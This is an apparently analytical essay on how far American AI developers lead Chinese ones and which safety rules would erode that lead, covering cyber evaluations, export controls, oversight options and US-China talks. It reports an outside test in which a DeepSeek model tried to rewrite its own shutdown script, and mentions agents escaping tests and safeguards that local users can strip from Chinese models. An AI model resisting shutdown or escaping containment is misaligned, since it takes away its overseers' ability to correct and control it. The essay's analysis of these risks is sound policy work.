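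The blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these estimates usually measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese ones can do now. How long China will need to reach today's American level is a forecast, and could be quite different. Progress also comes in jumps, so the gap shrinks with a Chinese release and widens again with the next American one. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched one American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but remained more than ten points behind the leaders on a separate index.

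These figures mostly compare released models. American companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so their lead is probably longer when unreleased models are counted.

The lead in hacking is especially important because hacking is what alarmed the White House. In government tests in July, CAISI found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 well behind newer American models at hacking and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Those results do not support a June Axios report that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones.

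The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly protected companies but doesn't show whether it can defeat a good security team.

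A fair estimate of the American lead over China in 2026 is four to eight months. China could overtake the United States if American research stopped for a year, but a delay of a few weeks would probably not be enough.

### Which rules would slow American research

The race depends mainly on how quickly companies can develop the next model. A rule can delay the release of the current model while barely slowing that development.

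| Form of oversight | Delay before release | Computing power used | Delay to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, safety plans and audits | None | Almost none | Negligible |
| Isolation and monitoring of risky tests | None | Some, for monitoring | Small |
| Government testing before release | One to four weeks | Little | None if research continues |
| Approval before every release | Weeks or months, depending on the queue | Little | None if research continues |
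| A wait before the company itself may use a new model | The length of the wait | Little | Direct |
| Limits on training or automated AI research | Depends on the limit | Little | Direct and possibly large |

The time given for government testing is realistic. The British and American institutes published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after that model came out.

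A delayed release still slows research somewhat, because the company loses revenue it could have spent on chips. This effect was probably small for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could keep using the model internally.

The race objection applies more strongly to the SAFE AI Act because the Act would require testing before companies use a model internally and could restrict automated research. The objection has little force against the state laws already in effect or the Accord, because none of them makes a company wait.

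### What China requires of its own companies

Tech Brew noted in May that Chinese companies already need regulators' approval before they launch a model. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard called for companies to test a model on at least 2,000 questions and for the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate forbidden list.

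China's approval rules for public chatbots are closer to licensing than anything in US federal law. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading American models, which is some evidence that approval rules need not cripple an AI industry. The evidence is limited because we don't know how fast those developers would have moved without the rules.

The Chinese rules deal much less with frontier risk. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own research, so they would not have required a Chinese developer to contain tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face breach. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on political censorship. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance security against the benefits of letting anyone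 download a model.

Chinese policy may be changing. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for better measures against loss of control. On October 16, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models online and that open-source releases would receive automatic licenses. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two developers soon completed the registration for overseas use. The controls would restrict little at first, but they could give Beijing a ready procedure for restricting more later.

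DeepSeek then adopted its own limits. On December 3 it published a policy that sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A model approved for the company's online service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

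The policy followed an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Although the policy is only a voluntary pledge, it weakens the claim that Chinese developers will keep racing regardless of the danger. But neither this policy nor the export rules are evidence that China would slow its research in response to a US slowdown.

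### Chinese models inside American companies

A US rule on developers cannot stop people from using Chinese models whose weights they can download, and many American companies already use them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compared the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment through American telephone networks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that removing Chinese models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

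IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from the investigation. Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It runs its versions on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so China mostly gains influence from their use of the models.

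These companies adopted Chinese models when no binding federal rule was slowing American developers. The chairs attributed the trend to low cost, easy customization, good performance and the lack of a competitive American alternative. Repealing or avoiding safety rules would not create that alternative, though long or unpredictable release delays could give customers another reason to switch to Chinese models.

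Chinese models undo the benefit of American rules for some harms but not others. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, and people who run it on their own computers can remove its safeguards. A filter on an American model therefore protects hospitals from hackers only until a Chinese model of similar ability is available to download. But a rule that requires companies to contain their agents during tests keeps its full benefit whatever China does, because Chinese models do not affect whether OpenAI's agents escape from a test in California.

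### Keeping the lead without going faster

The United States can also protect its lead by making it harder for China to catch up. Its main tool is export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022. Webster noted that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve their users while training their next models. In November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing could delay the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

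Smuggling weakens the controls. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, although the same newsletter cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

Trump has not always made the US lead over China in AI his priority. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which earlier rules had barred, in return for a share of the sales. Giving up part of the lead for revenue weakens his government's case that a few weeks of testing would put too much of that lead at risk.

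Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. The House report concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, limiting early access to a new American model could slow Chinese developers as well as criminals.

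Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would get the whole model at once. That could immediately erase a seven-month lead in that model's abilities. A duty to secure weights would therefore help the United States compete with China as well as improve safety, even if it took some engineers away from research.

### Trump's talks with Xi

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in late September 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, confirmed "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

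Trump ruled out closer cooperation as Xi's visit ended. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

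Trump's reasoning is sound for research that would make Chinese models more capable, but it does not apply to warnings about an escaped agent or an attack that neither government ordered. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to share ship designs to sign a 1972 agreement on preventing incidents between their navies at sea.

An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach, because neither side could easily check whether the other had secretly continued training. It is also easy for Xi to voice support for coordination while China is behind, since China would benefit less from a joint slowdown if it were ahead. But Trump has refused to discuss a slowdown, so the claim that China would never agree to one remains untested.

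### How much delay the lead can absorb

The remaining claim, that falling behind China would be worse than the risks of going fast, is the hardest to test. China has been about seven months behind the United States since 2023 without losing its independence or its AI industry, so a lag of a few months is not always a disaster. It could become one if AI starts to do most AI research, because the leader's advantage might then grow too large to overcome. A hostile government with the best hacking model could also do serious damage before others repaired their systems.

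Supporters of oversight reasonably reply that a lead is useful partly because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety. Carelessness can also shrink a lead. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause some training, and properly isolating its tests would probably have taken less time than the pause.

The table shows how much of the US lead would remain after different delays if China did not slow at all, the assumption least favorable to regulation. The leads are the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch AI measured. The 60-day wait is counted as a 126-day delay to superintelligence, based on a forecast mentioned earlier.

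| Measure applied to all American developers | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and release tests, while research continues | About 4 months left | About 7 months left | About 14 months left |
| One six-week pause in research | 2.6 months left | 5.6 months left | 12.6 months left |
| A 60-day wait before using each new model in research | None left | About 3 months left | About 10 months left |
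| A one-year halt to research | China 8 months ahead | China 5 months ahead | 2 months left |

Trump and Johnson are right that the United States would lose its lead in a one-year halt that China did not join, because the average lead is shorter than a year. But their argument does not hold for reporting, audits, secure testing and a month of government tests before release, which would barely reduce even a four-month lead.

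The 60-day wait is harder to judge. It would be reckless if the United States led China by four months and acceptable if it led by 14. At seven months, the answer depends on how much the wait would improve safety and how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models, since those that do would slow down too. Tighter chip controls could make such a wait acceptable by lengthening the lead first.

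The size of the lead also limits how long it is useful to withhold a model from the public. After four to eight months, hackers could probably download a Chinese model of similar ability, so a longer restriction would do little to stop them.
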